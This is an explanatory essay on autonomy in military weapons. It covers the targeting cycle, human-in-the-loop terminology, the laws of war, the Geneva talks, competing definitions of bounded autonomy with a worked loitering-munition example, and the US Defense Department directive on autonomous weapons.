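# Bounded and unbounded autonomy in military AI, and whether autonomous weapons need red lines

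## Background: how targets are chosen and where autonomy enters

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This definition is close to the Pentagon's, but other governments define the term differently. Some of the guns that defend warships against incoming missiles have been able to work this way since the 1980s. Newer autonomous weapons include small attack drones that use cameras and image-recognition software to continue an attack after jamming cuts the radio link to the pilot. Governments disagree about how far to go in using such weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, want states to ban some of them.

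*Targeting people* (2019), a paper by the disarmament group Article 36, describes attacks in which the people who decide to attack do not choose exactly when and where the weapon will strike. Sensors gather data about the surroundings, and software compares the data with a stored target profile, such as the outline of a tank or the signal of a particular radar. If they match, the weapon can strike.

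Most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on three "critical functions": identifying, selecting and engaging a target. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) reproduces the working definition that UN expert talks had reached by November 2024. It covers a system that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. Autonomy in other tasks does not count, so a drone can take off, navigate and land by itself and still fall outside the definition if a person picks the target and gives the order to fire.

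### The targeting cycle

Choosing a target is mostly staff work, and much of it happens long before anyone fires. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the US process, which has six phases that staffs may repeat or run at the same time. Deliberate targeting deals with targets that planners know about in advance.

The cycle starts with objectives, when the commander states the operation's purpose, ranks the most important kinds of target, sets the criteria for identifying them and names the people who may approve them. Software has had little part in this stage, but it is beginning to help with planning. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) describes Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon launched in March 2025 to combine intelligence and sensor data for commanders, who keep the final authority over weapons.

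Target development comes next. If the objective is control of the air, analysts break the enemy's air defences down into radars, missile sites, airfields and command posts, and work out which ones the others depend on. They build a file on each candidate. A board then validates each candidate by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the military's own orders on when it may use force). Staff also keep a no-strike list of places that the law or those rules protect, such as hospitals, schools and religious sites.

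Software now does a good deal of the searching and sorting in this phase. The best-known American system is Maven, which began as a tool for detecting objects in drone imagery and video. In February 2024 the Pentagon announced that AI had identified targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria, according to The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting is Already Here*. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US regional command used Maven by March 2026. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) cites a US Army demonstration in which 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This figure measures labour and does not show whether the smaller team chose its targets equally well. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also lists China, Russia, Ukraine and the UK among the countries whose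 forces use AI in targeting.

In the third phase, specialists match weapons to targets. They work out which part of the target is vulnerable, what weapon would damage it and how much the strike would harm nearby civilians. Computer models have long helped them predict damage from inputs such as the target's size and hardness and the angle at which the weapon arrives. Dorsey notes that AI systems can go further by simulating possible battles and suggesting how to improve a strike plan. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine does not allow casualty estimates alone to determine whether a strike goes ahead. When the expected harm passes a set threshold, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

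The commander then approves, rejects or amends the ranked list of targets, and staff assign forces and issue orders. Software can prepare nearly everything the commander reviews, but under the doctrine a human still gives the approval. In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the attack, checking that the target is still at its recorded location and still worth hitting. An autonomous weapon would operate in this phase. In the last phase, analysts assess the damage, including any harm to civilians, and recommend whether to strike again. Image-recognition software could help here too, though Dorsey finds that militaries are introducing AI mainly into target development, weapon matching and the attack itself.

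### The fast version

Many targets, such as a missile launcher on a lorry, appear without warning and may move before a board can meet. The US military uses a quicker sequence for these targets: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traces the phrase to a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force. Planned attacks go through the same steps, but mostly to confirm decisions that people have already made.

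To find a target, operators and analysts watch sensor feeds for something that may be worth attacking, and decide whether to dismiss it, keep watching or pass it on. Software can scan the same feeds and flag objects. Operators and analysts then "fix" the target, which means confirming what it is and exactly where it is, using its appearance, its electronic signals or a friend-or-foe transponder. Software can do part of this by comparing sensor data with a target profile. They then track the target, and if they lose it they have to fix it again. Some weapons can take over the tracking. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that destroys itself on impact, could pursue a target selected by an operator even after the drone lost its data link.

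The fourth step, confusingly also named "target", includes most of the legal and command decisions. Staff check the candidate against the law, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians, and someone with the authority approves the attack. A decision-support system can propose the target and supply the estimates, while a person still decides whether to approve. In the "engage" step, a crew receives the order and fires. In the "assess" step, people check whether the weapon hit and what it did, and software can sort through the footage.

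An autonomous weapon changes the order of these steps. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where radio links do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile. The missile then switches on its seeker, looks for an aircraft and steers towards the one it identifies, and nobody can overrule it. Because the human decision comes before the finding and fixing, people approve a kind of target in a certain place rather than an object they have seen.

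Efforts to shorten the sequence predate AI. The 2018 doctrine noted that one aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons might complete every step with much less coordination and a quicker approval. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 but has not published it. According to Amoussou, citing Bloomberg, a human operator starts each action under the existing procedures, while the new version envisions AI starting some steps under human supervision. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

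### In, on and out of the loop

Writers often sort weapons by the operator's place in the decision "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the three usual phrases for that place to official US categories.

A human is "in the loop" when the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A typical example is a fire-and-forget missile, which guides itself to the target its operator chose and which US policy classes as semi-autonomous. A human is "on the loop" when the weapon can select and engage targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has deployed since 1980, works roughly like this in its automatic mode. Horowitz says the crew can turn this mode on when more threats are coming in than a person could follow. A human is "out of the loop" when the weapon needs no further intervention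 after activation. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, could detect and destroy enemy radars, and Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

Many specialists would like to drop phrases such as "a human in the loop". Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons in 2023, objects that they suggest a kind of constant supervision that even conventional weapons lack. They also blur the moments before a shot with the longer chain of command that sends a weapon into battle. There is always a person in that chain, so an official can promise "a human in the loop" while committing to very little about human control just before the weapon fires.

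The same hardware can also carry different labels depending on orders and settings. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. But according to Just Security, its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which would put the human in the loop.

Horowitz makes this complaint as someone who wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, but scholars with other concerns have reached a similar view. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that anyone who cares about human control should begin with the whole targeting process, since that is where people exercise it. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, starts from much the same point and concludes that weapons that perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, as long as people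 still decide when and how to use them. Much then depends on how detailed those earlier decisions are.

### The legal rules

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to every attack, whatever weapon is used. Its main rules on attacks are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law binds all states to the core of the same rules. Three of these rules matter most here, and Voss's *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* treats each as a separate decision that depends on good intelligence.

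- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian property. They may hit a lorry taking shells to the front, but not an identical lorry taking flour to a bakery.
- Proportionality: attackers must not go ahead if they expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Flattening a block of flats full of families to kill one sniper on the roof would break this rule.
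- Precautions in attack: attackers must do what is feasible to spare civilians. If the workers at an arms factory go home in the evening and nothing is lost by waiting, the attack should come at night.

None of this changes when software proposes the target, but it can become harder to do well. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, describes a fictional commander who has ninety seconds to accept or refuse a target recommended by an ally's AI model, and a legal officer who has thirty of those seconds to advise. The author, writing as someone who has "been in the room", argues that published Australian doctrine does not yet settle how the three rules apply to such a recommendation.

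Article 36 of the same protocol, after which the disarmament group is named, also requires states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare before they reach the battlefield and determine whether their use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A commander can still use a weapon unlawfully after it passes this review. Software complicates the review because a system may change afterwards. Legal scholars cited by The Cove are debating whether an AI decision-support system needs a new review each time its developers update or retrain the model.

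### The Geneva talks

States discuss rules specifically for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or prohibits particular weapons through separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. Informal meetings of experts began in 2014, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. The ICRC and campaign groups may attend and speak, but they have no say in decisions. The group meets in Geneva, works through draft text (still under discussion in 2025) and reports to the states that have joined the convention, which would have to agree to any new protocol. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text that every other state supports. But any text they adopted would have at least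 the acquiescence of the United States, Russia and China, all of which belong to the convention.

Delegations have not agreed on what people should keep control of. *The Human Element In Decisions About The Use Of Force* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, lists the candidates states have proposed: the weapon, its critical functions, each attack, the targeting process as a whole and the final decision to use force. A rule about critical functions restricts what the weapon may do after launch, while a rule about the targeting process could leave the weapon unrestricted and instead limit the people and software that draw up the target list. So for any policy on autonomous weapons, one has to ask who sets the limits on autonomy, at which step, and whether any are fixed in advance.

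## What it means for autonomy to be bounded or unbounded

People call a weapon's autonomy "bounded" in three senses. Some definitions of autonomy require a system to work within limits that people have set. The settings and orders for a particular mission can confine a weapon to certain targets, in a certain area, for a certain time. Some governments also have policies that rule out a category of weapon before anyone builds it. No government uses "bounded" and "unbounded" as official classes, but the words are useful for comparing policies as long as the speaker makes clear which sense they mean, because a weapon can be bounded in one sense and unbounded in another.

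### Bounds in the concept

Official definitions differ over whether an autonomous system works out its own course of action or carries out tasks within parameters that people have set. The Pentagon's advisers have used both ideas. The Defense Science Board, which gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, defined autonomy in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) as a capability that makes some action of a system automatic or, "within programmed boundaries", self-governing. The board wanted the military to use more autonomy and thought that a false picture of computers acting without control was getting in the way. It replied that people supervise every autonomous system at some level and that the software limits what the computer may decide, so on this view no autonomy is unbounded.

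The board also advised the Pentagon to stop ranking systems by "levels of autonomy". A drone can be at two levels at once if it plans its own route while a person chooses its targets, and the division of work can change between take-off and attack. The board wanted designers to decide openly whether the computer or a person does each task in each phase of a mission, so limits on autonomy would apply to particular tasks.

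The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) set a stricter standard for autonomy than the board had used four years earlier. It classed a system that follows fixed rules without deviation as automated but not autonomous. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action" to reach its goals, using what it knows about the world, itself and the situation. The board still expected people to limit what the system may do. It described autonomy as the result of delegating a decision to an entity with authority to act "within specific boundaries", and added that no machine and no person is truly autonomous in the strict sense.

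The change in definition affects how real weapons are classified. A ship's gun that fires at any incoming object whose speed and course match a fixed rule has some autonomy under the 2012 definition but is only automated under the 2016 one. The US directive defines autonomy by the operator's role, not by how the software works, so the gun could count as autonomous under it however simple its rule.

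NATO's 2020 glossary combines freedom and limits by describing a system that pursues "desired goals, within defined parameters" through a course of action that may be unpredictable. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022), who reproduce the entry in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, object that the goals could be anything from a government's political aims to the machine's next task. The entry is just as open about the parameters, which could limit the system to one radar site or a whole province.

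The UK Ministry of Defence used to set a much more demanding test for autonomy. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), a doctrine manual it has since withdrawn, reserved the word "autonomous" for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". If a commander ordered such a system to stop an enemy brigade from crossing a river, it would have to understand why the commander wanted this, and then decide whether to destroy the bridge, attack the column or hold fire because the brigade had turned back. The manual classed a system that followed predefined rules as automated.

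In a 2016 statement to the Geneva talks, British officials said that a fully autonomous weapon would do more than follow rules "within defined parameters". NATO uses the same phrase to describe what an autonomous system does. According to Taddeo and Blanchard, Britain adopted the NATO term without giving up its own, so the same machine could meet one definition but not the other.

*So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, from the US Air Force's Air University, traces the British wording back to 2011. It argues that the wording implies something close to general AI, with a degree of self-awareness, which no state would be likely to put in a weapon. The British test looks less remote now that the company Scale AI is, according to Just Security, promoting "agentic warfare", in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out actions with many steps. It is hard to say whether such software "understands"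 a commander's intent, and the British definition included no way of checking.

### Bounds on operation

A commander can limit any weapon on a given mission, whatever its official label. The limits usually cover what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times, and each can vary separately. For example, a landmine stays where soldiers lay it and explodes once, but it can stay active for decades. A ship's defensive gun can fire at many targets in a few minutes, but only near the ship and only while the crew leaves it switched on.

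The 2023 version of the US directive requires testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its attacks within a time and area that match the intentions of the commander and operator, according to the annotated text published by CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so how tight the limits are depends on what the commander intends.

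Limits on targets can loosen as conditions change during a battle. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones may now hunt for them one by one, the order to attack a group that people had seen becomes close to an order to attack any tank in the area.

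These limits also depend on whether the weapon may change its own mission. Delegates at the 2019 Geneva talks listed the ability to "redefine or modify objectives" among the characteristics that might matter. For example, a drone might be ordered to attack radars but have software that can add radio masts to the target list if it finds no radars, because masts also give off signals. The commander's limits would then last only until the software changed them. A weapon that keeps learning in the field raises a milder version of the same problem, because its target profile for a radar may gradually shift even if its orders stay the same.

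### Bounds in policy

A policy is bounded when it rules out some category of weapon or use beforehand. US policy did not rule out any lethal autonomous weapons when the Defense Science Board examined it in 2016. C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016) quotes the board's finding that there were "no proscriptions for the development of lethal autonomous weapon systems". Such weapons only had to go through a much more rigorous process of review and approval. NATO's plan for adopting autonomous systems also names no weapon that the allies must not build, though it commits them to international law and to six principles, including reliability and accountability. One of the plan's goals is still to reach a shared understanding of what an autonomous system is.

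A wide definition can therefore cover weapons without prohibiting them. In evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, a witness said that a definition based on the critical functions covers air defences on warships, systems that protect tanks from incoming missiles and, in a very basic form, landmines.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, another Washington think tank, proposes widening the US definition further to include software that picks targets and directs drones. This would bring more systems under the Pentagon's rules without banning any of them. The paper also supports faster US adoption of autonomy.

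The former British policy had the opposite problem, because under its definition the UK gave up nothing it planned to build. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence wrote that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. In the next sentence it added that such systems did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". According to Taddeo and Blanchard, the campaign group Article 36 warned that such statements could look progressive without restraining British weapons development. The roboticist Noel Sharkey told Army Technology that the definition gave the impression that autonomous weapons might never exist, whereas roboticists call a robot autonomous if it has sensors and is controlled only by a computer program.

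A demanding definition can set a limit before the technology exists, while no army yet depends on the weapon. States banned blinding lasers early, for example, but engineers already knew how to build them, and states could say what they were giving up. Taddeo and Blanchard argue that a ban on machines with "understanding" and "intent" would leave existing weapons unregulated and draw attention away from them.

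UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality*, which summarises the Lords committee's 2023 report, treats autonomy as a spectrum and recommends separate definitions for "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons. The government refused in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024), because it worried that any official definition could become the starting point for a ban. It also objected that the committee's definitions were based on what a system could do, regardless of the controls on it. A ban based on them might catch a weapon whose controls prevent it from ever acting autonomously.

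This is a reasonable objection to bans on hardware. A ban could avoid the problem by covering how a military sets up and uses the weapon, although inspectors would find a software setting harder to check than a missile.

### One munition, three settings

A worked example shows how far the senses can separate. A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that flies over an area until it has a target, then dives into it and explodes. Imagine one that flies at 100 kilometres an hour, recognises radars and military vehicles, and offers its operator three settings:

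- One radar: it attacks a single radar that the operator has picked.
- Search box: it attacks any radar of a listed type that it detects within an area of 10 square kilometres over the next 30 minutes.
- Open-ended: it attacks any military target it finds, anywhere, until someone recalls it.

| Setting | Concept | Operation | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radar | Bounded: it carries out a person's choice | Bounded: one known object | No category ban in the 2012 US directive |
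| Search box | Bounded: it applies a fixed rule within set parameters | Bounded in target type, area and time | No category ban in the 2012 US directive |
| Open-ended | Closer to unbounded: it must plan its own search and choose among targets | Unbounded in area and time, with a very broad target list | No category ban in the 2012 US directive |

The last column is the same for all three settings, even though the operational limits range from very tight to almost none. Other policies would divide the settings differently. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would cover the search box and the open-ended setting. A ban using the old British definition would cover neither, because even the open-ended munition only matches sensor data to a list.

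The settings also differ in how many targets the munition could attack that nobody had located when it took off. A simple estimate is

N = A × (d + r × t)

where N is the number of such targets within reach, A is the area in square kilometres, d is the number per square kilometre at launch, r is the number per square kilometre that arrive or switch on each hour, and t is the time in hours. All the figures that follow are invented for illustration.

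For the single radar, N is zero by design. The munition can still hit something else, and an ambulance may have parked beside the radar since the operator last looked.

For the search box, suppose there is one unlocated radar of the listed type for every 50 square kilometres (d = 0.02) and r is 0.01. Then N = 10 × (0.02 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.25, or an average of one radar that nobody had known about for every four missions. Doubling the area doubles N to 0.5, while doubling the time only raises it to 0.3, because most of the radars were there from the start.

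The open-ended setting has no box, so the area within reach grows as the munition flies. After half an hour it could be anywhere within 50 kilometres of its launch point, a circle of about 7,850 square kilometres. If there is one unlocated military target for every 10 square kilometres (d = 0.1) and r is 0.05, about 980 targets lie within reach. After an hour the radius has doubled, the area has quadrupled and about 4,700 targets lie within reach. The munition will fly over only a small part of this circle and can destroy only one target, but the commander cannot know before launch which part or which target it will be.

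In this example, the box reduces N much more than the target list does. If the munition could attack any military target but had to stay inside the 10 square kilometres, N after half an hour would drop from 980 to about 1.3. If it could attack only the listed radars but had no box, N would drop to about 200.

The expected number of mistakes also grows with area. Suppose there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre and the software mistakes one in a thousand for a military vehicle. After half an hour, an average of about 39 misidentified vehicles would be within reach of the open-ended munition, compared with 0.05 inside the box.

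Real targets are spread unevenly, so a small box over a front line or a town may be more dangerous than a large one over the sea. The formula also leaves out the advantage a commander gains from knowing what is in the box.

Outsiders can struggle to tell which setting a military has used. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. According to Just Security, some analysts concluded that the drone had attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operator. That would put it near the search box or the open-ended setting. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

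The concept of autonomy can cause confusion because a weapon such as Russia's V2U drone can meet one standard of full autonomy but not another. Just Security reports that the drone can find, select and attack targets without an operator. CSIS calls it "fully autonomous", but says in the same passage that nobody has yet fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, which it describes as the ability to take a goal and work out everything else, from the route to the method of attack.

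### Comparing the official definitions

Taddeo and Blanchard compared 12 definitions of autonomous weapons that governments and international bodies proposed between 2012 and 2020. They found four recurring features: autonomy, the ability to adapt, human control and the purpose of the weapon. Only the French and Chinese definitions mentioned learning or adaptation, which Taddeo and Blanchard consider essential because a weapon that adapts is harder to predict. Several governments treated autonomy as the absence of human control. Taddeo and Blanchard think this is a mistake, because a machine can do a task without help while a person watches and can stop it.

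Some of the definitions in their collection sort the three settings in surprising ways. The Dutch definition of 2017 covers weapons that select and engage targets matching predefined criteria when nobody can stop the attack after launch. The search-box munition meets this definition if it has no radio link. The open-ended munition is much less restricted but doesn't meet it, because someone can recall the munition. If jamming cuts the link, the munition seems to become an autonomous weapon in mid-flight under this definition. China's 2018 list of characteristics also included that the device cannot be stopped.

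Norway did not count existing, highly automatic weapons as "fully autonomous" if they worked within tight limits of space and time. Its statement gave no figures for these limits, though ten square kilometres and 30 minutes might be tight enough. For these weapons, the limits decide whether the term "fully autonomous" applies.

Taddeo and Blanchard propose their own definition, which they call value-neutral. An autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal state to reach a goal without another agent's direct intervention, as the munition does when it goes from searching to tracking. A more advanced weapon can also change the rules that govern such switches, as a learning system might. The weapon must also be able to identify, select or attack its target without another agent's intervention. Because any one of these abilities is enough, the definition could include even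 the munition with one radar to attack, if it carries out the attack by itself. The definition excludes landmines because they only react to a trigger. Taddeo and Blanchard leave it to ethics and law to decide which autonomous weapons are acceptable.

Other comparisons group the definitions differently. *Failure to define killer robots means failure to regulate them*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, sorts the definitions on offer around the 2017 Geneva meeting by whether they focus on human-machine interaction, the autonomy of whole systems or the autonomy of particular functions. Koniar (2024), in *On the Definition of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, contrasts definitions based on the relation between human and machine with those based on the complexity of the machine's decisions. He argues that neither approach has yet produced a definition that could serve as a basis for regulation.

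That conclusion is fair if the definition alone has to determine what is forbidden. It is less of a problem if a treaty or policy uses a broad definition to set which weapons it covers and separately lists the targets, areas or uses it forbids. Such a rule could cover both the search-box and open-ended munitions as autonomous weapons but ban only the open-ended one. States would still have to agree on the limits, which may be harder than agreeing on the definition.

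### Whether any weapon is really unbounded

One objection to the distinction is that every weapon has limits. A loitering munition has limited fuel and range and carries one warhead, so "unbounded" seems to describe no existing weapon.

This is a serious point for small drones. A drone with 15 minutes of battery and a range of 5 kilometres can reach an area of at most about 79 square kilometres. With the same invented densities as before, that area would contain about nine unlocated military targets, compared with 980 for the larger munition after half an hour. The battery would restrict this drone more than many written rules would.

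But fuel and payload limit only how much damage a weapon can do, not what it hits. The same warhead can destroy an ammunition lorry or a bus. Engineers choose a battery's size based on cost and weight, without knowing who will be living under the flight path, and they can fit a bigger one later. The limits also apply to each drone separately, so a commander who wants more attacks can launch more drones.

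It makes more sense to use "unbounded" for what people have authorised a weapon to do than for what it can physically do. The open-ended munition has a finite range, but it is unbounded in area because nobody has set a limit on where it may operate. Similarly, a policy is unbounded if it allows any task to be delegated. Both are matters of degree, and it helps to specify which limit is missing.

The law provides another kind of limit. The UK Ministry of Defence argued in 2024 that existing law already prohibits the irresponsible conduct that worried the Lords committee. A commander who launched the open-ended munition over a crowded city would probably break the duty to take precautions, but the same setting might be lawful over an empty stretch of sea. The law sets no maximum search area or flight time for such a weapon, so the commander has to judge each case, often before anyone knows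 what the munition will find.

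## How US policy defines autonomy and what it limits

The United States also leaves much of this judgment to commanders, but it regulates how autonomous weapons reach them. The main rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sorts weapons by what an operator decides, lists what testers must check, and requires senior officials to approve some weapons. Ashton Carter issued the first version as deputy secretary of defense in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version in the same post. Horowitz calls the 2012 version the world's first policy on autonomous weapons.

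The directive binds only the Defense Department. Human Rights Watch (2023), which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign, points out that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, although the agency has been actively involved in using armed drones.

### Who selects the target

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised ("on the loop") autonomous weapons, which an operator must be able to stop before they do unacceptable damage. A ship's gun that selects and engages targets itself is therefore autonomous even if a sailor is watching and can switch it off.

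A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, control when the weapon fires and steer it to its target, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack.

The distinction between the two classes therefore depends on what counts as selecting a target. The 2023 text defines target selection as the "identification" of a target or a specific group of targets for engagement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) had defined it as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, which more clearly describes a decision. Software can identify a tank in an image without deciding to attack it, so the newer wording could make the two classes harder to distinguish.

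Ukraine used drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025. According to Just Security, operators chose the final targets on their screens, while software on the drones identified and ranked targets and kept the drones flying when the radio signal dropped. The Pentagon would probably class these drones as semi-autonomous, because its definition covers weapons whose software identifies potential targets if a person still chooses among them.

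The 2012 directive left "specific target group" undefined. The 2023 version defines it as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or flotilla of ships, rather than a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank. An operator who tells a munition to attack the six tanks parked by a bridge has therefore selected a target group. If the operator instead tells it to attack any T-72 it finds, the munition selects the targets, which makes it autonomous.

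The directive explicitly excludes classes as broad as "any armored vehicle," although Just Security infers this only from the directive's examples. The article's stronger criticism is that the directive does not explain how tightly a group must hold together. The text does not address tanks that scatter before the drones arrive, and it sets no maximum size for a group.

The class also depends on how the military intends to use a weapon, so identical drones can fall into different classes. To guard against abuse of this rule, the directive requires a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes to meet the rules for autonomous weapons. Commanders also need specific approval before using a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously.

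Some missiles find their target only after launch, when their seeker switches on. The directive still treats them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets an operator selected. Suppose a crew fires such a missile at a warship 60 seconds' flight away. At 30 knots, the warship can move about 900 metres before the missile arrives, so the seeker has to search at least that far around the warship's original position. It will find only the warship if the area is otherwise empty, but if a ferry has sailed in, the missile may hit the ferry. The directive would count this as an "unintended engagement" by a semi-autonomous weapon.

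### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and aircraft, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by laser or wire, mines, unexploded ordnance or anything that is not a weapon system. Some of these exclusions are easy to understand because an unguided shell does not select a target, and an operator who steers a missile by wire controls where it is aimed throughout the flight.

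The exemption for mines and cyber weapons is harder to understand. Nobody picks out a mine's victims, and malicious software can spread to computers its creators never chose. The directive doesn't explain the exemption, though other rules may still restrict these weapons.

In 2023 the Pentagon added an exclusion to the directive for systems that are not weapons, and this exclusion matters more as militaries adopt targeting software. A program that recommends targets to a staff officer doesn't fire anything, so it seems to fall outside the directive. CSIS wants to close this gap by extending the definition. The directive also doesn't cover an unarmed drone that finds a target and sends its position to a missile battery, although it does cover the missile.

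Horowitz stresses that the directive also does not restrict experiments or prototypes, because the first senior review comes only when a weapon is about to enter formal development. For the largest programmes this point is "Milestone B", a fixed decision point in the Pentagon's purchasing process, and for others it comes after the preliminary design review. But a military service cannot skip the second review by calling its weapon a prototype, because the directive counts even a prototype as fielded once the service makes it available for operational use.

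### The two senior reviews

Every weapon the directive covers must go through realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review, based on a design and a set of plans. They check that the weapon will allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that it will complete attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and that its method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.

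At the second review, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research chief, and the officials look for evidence rather than plans. Tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Crews must have training that explains what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do. Lawyers must have completed a full review. The service must also be able to detect changes in the battlefield, the incoming data or the weapon's use that are large enough to cause failures.

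An approval covers only the version of the weapon that officials considered. If engineers substantially change its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures, it needs two new reviews. For example, a munition approved to hunt radars in a desert would probably need new reviews if its makers retrained it to attack lorries in towns. Human Rights Watch notes that this rule responds to an old complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The directive does not define how large a change must be to count as substantial, so a long series of small software updates could make it unclear when new reviews are required.

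### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, aircraft or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attacks, and that select only "materiel" (equipment, as opposed to people)
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by attacking only materiel
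- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack

These weapons still go through the tests, legal reviews and purchasing approvals that apply to other weapons. The 2023 version added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. It also extended the exemption for bases and crewed craft to "networked" defence, in which the weapon does not have to be at the place it protects.

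The Pentagon also dropped a design rule in the 2023 directive. The 2012 version required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle not start selecting new targets by itself if it lost its radio link. A weapon meant to do this would still count as autonomous and need a review, so the change does not open a clear loophole. But designers no longer have an explicit instruction about what a weapon should do when its link is jammed, and jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy.

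The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The 2012 version of the directive did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 version removed this exception, but elsewhere it still requires the military services to review the legality of any autonomous weapon they buy or modify. A weapon that skips the senior reviews should therefore still get a legal review, but the three senior officials would not have to check that it had. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defence act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

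### Four weapons and the rules

The effect of these rules is easier to see in particular cases.

| Weapon | Class | Senior reviews? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile | Semi-autonomous | No | An operator selects the target |
| Warship's close-in gun in automatic mode | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | It defends a crewed ship against incoming missiles |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Autonomous | Yes | A type of radar is not a specific target group |
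| Drone that seeks people | Autonomous | Yes | The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only materiel |

The missile is exempt from the reviews only if the operator chooses its target. If a crew fired it towards a stretch of sea where they only hoped to find an enemy ship, the missile would be selecting the target and would need the reviews.

The Phalanx gun is more autonomous than the missile, since it chooses which incoming objects to shoot and when, but Horowitz confirms that its role exempts it from senior review. The same gun could defend an uncrewed ship under the third exemption. It would lose its exemption if the navy set it to target enemy sailors or sent it ashore to search for vehicles to destroy.

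A loitering munition that searches an area for a certain type of radar, such as Israel's Harpy, selects its own target. Although it attacks equipment, the materiel exemptions do not cover it because it is not defending anything. A munition that could only attack one known radar chosen by an operator would be semi-autonomous and exempt. The munition with three settings in the earlier example would need both reviews even if its crew only used the single-radar setting, because the reviews apply to weapons with an autonomous mode.

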